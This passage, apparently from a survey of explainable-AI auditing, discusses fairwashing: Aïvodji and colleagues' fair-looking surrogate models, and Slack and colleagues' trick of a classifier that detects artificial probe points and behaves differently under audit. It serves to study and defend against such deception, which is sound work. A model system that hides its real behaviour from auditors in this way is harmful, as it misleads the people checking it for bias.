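Aïvodji and colleagues also propose measuring the range of unfairness among surrogates that reach a given fidelity. If the range is wide, one fair-looking surrogate is poor evidence that the target is fair. For a neural network, the range was wider on the income data than on ProPublica's data, which is consistent with their finding that fairwashing was easier on the income data. Someone looking for fooling inputs could similarly fit several equally faithful surrogates and compare their top features. A feature that ranks highly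 in only one surrogate may be an accident of the fit, so it needs to be checked by querying the classifier before anyone bases a repair on it.

The check in *ReasonX*, a more recent safeguard, could expose a fairwashed tree wherever a contrast from the tree conflicts with the original model's answers. It would be less reliable against the trick Slack and colleagues describe, because the detector may recognise random points as artificial when they don't preserve the links between features. Neither trick would fool an exact method, which would analyse the whole classifier, including both its parts and the detector. But an exact method would need the classifier's internals, which a dishonest owner has good reason to withhold.
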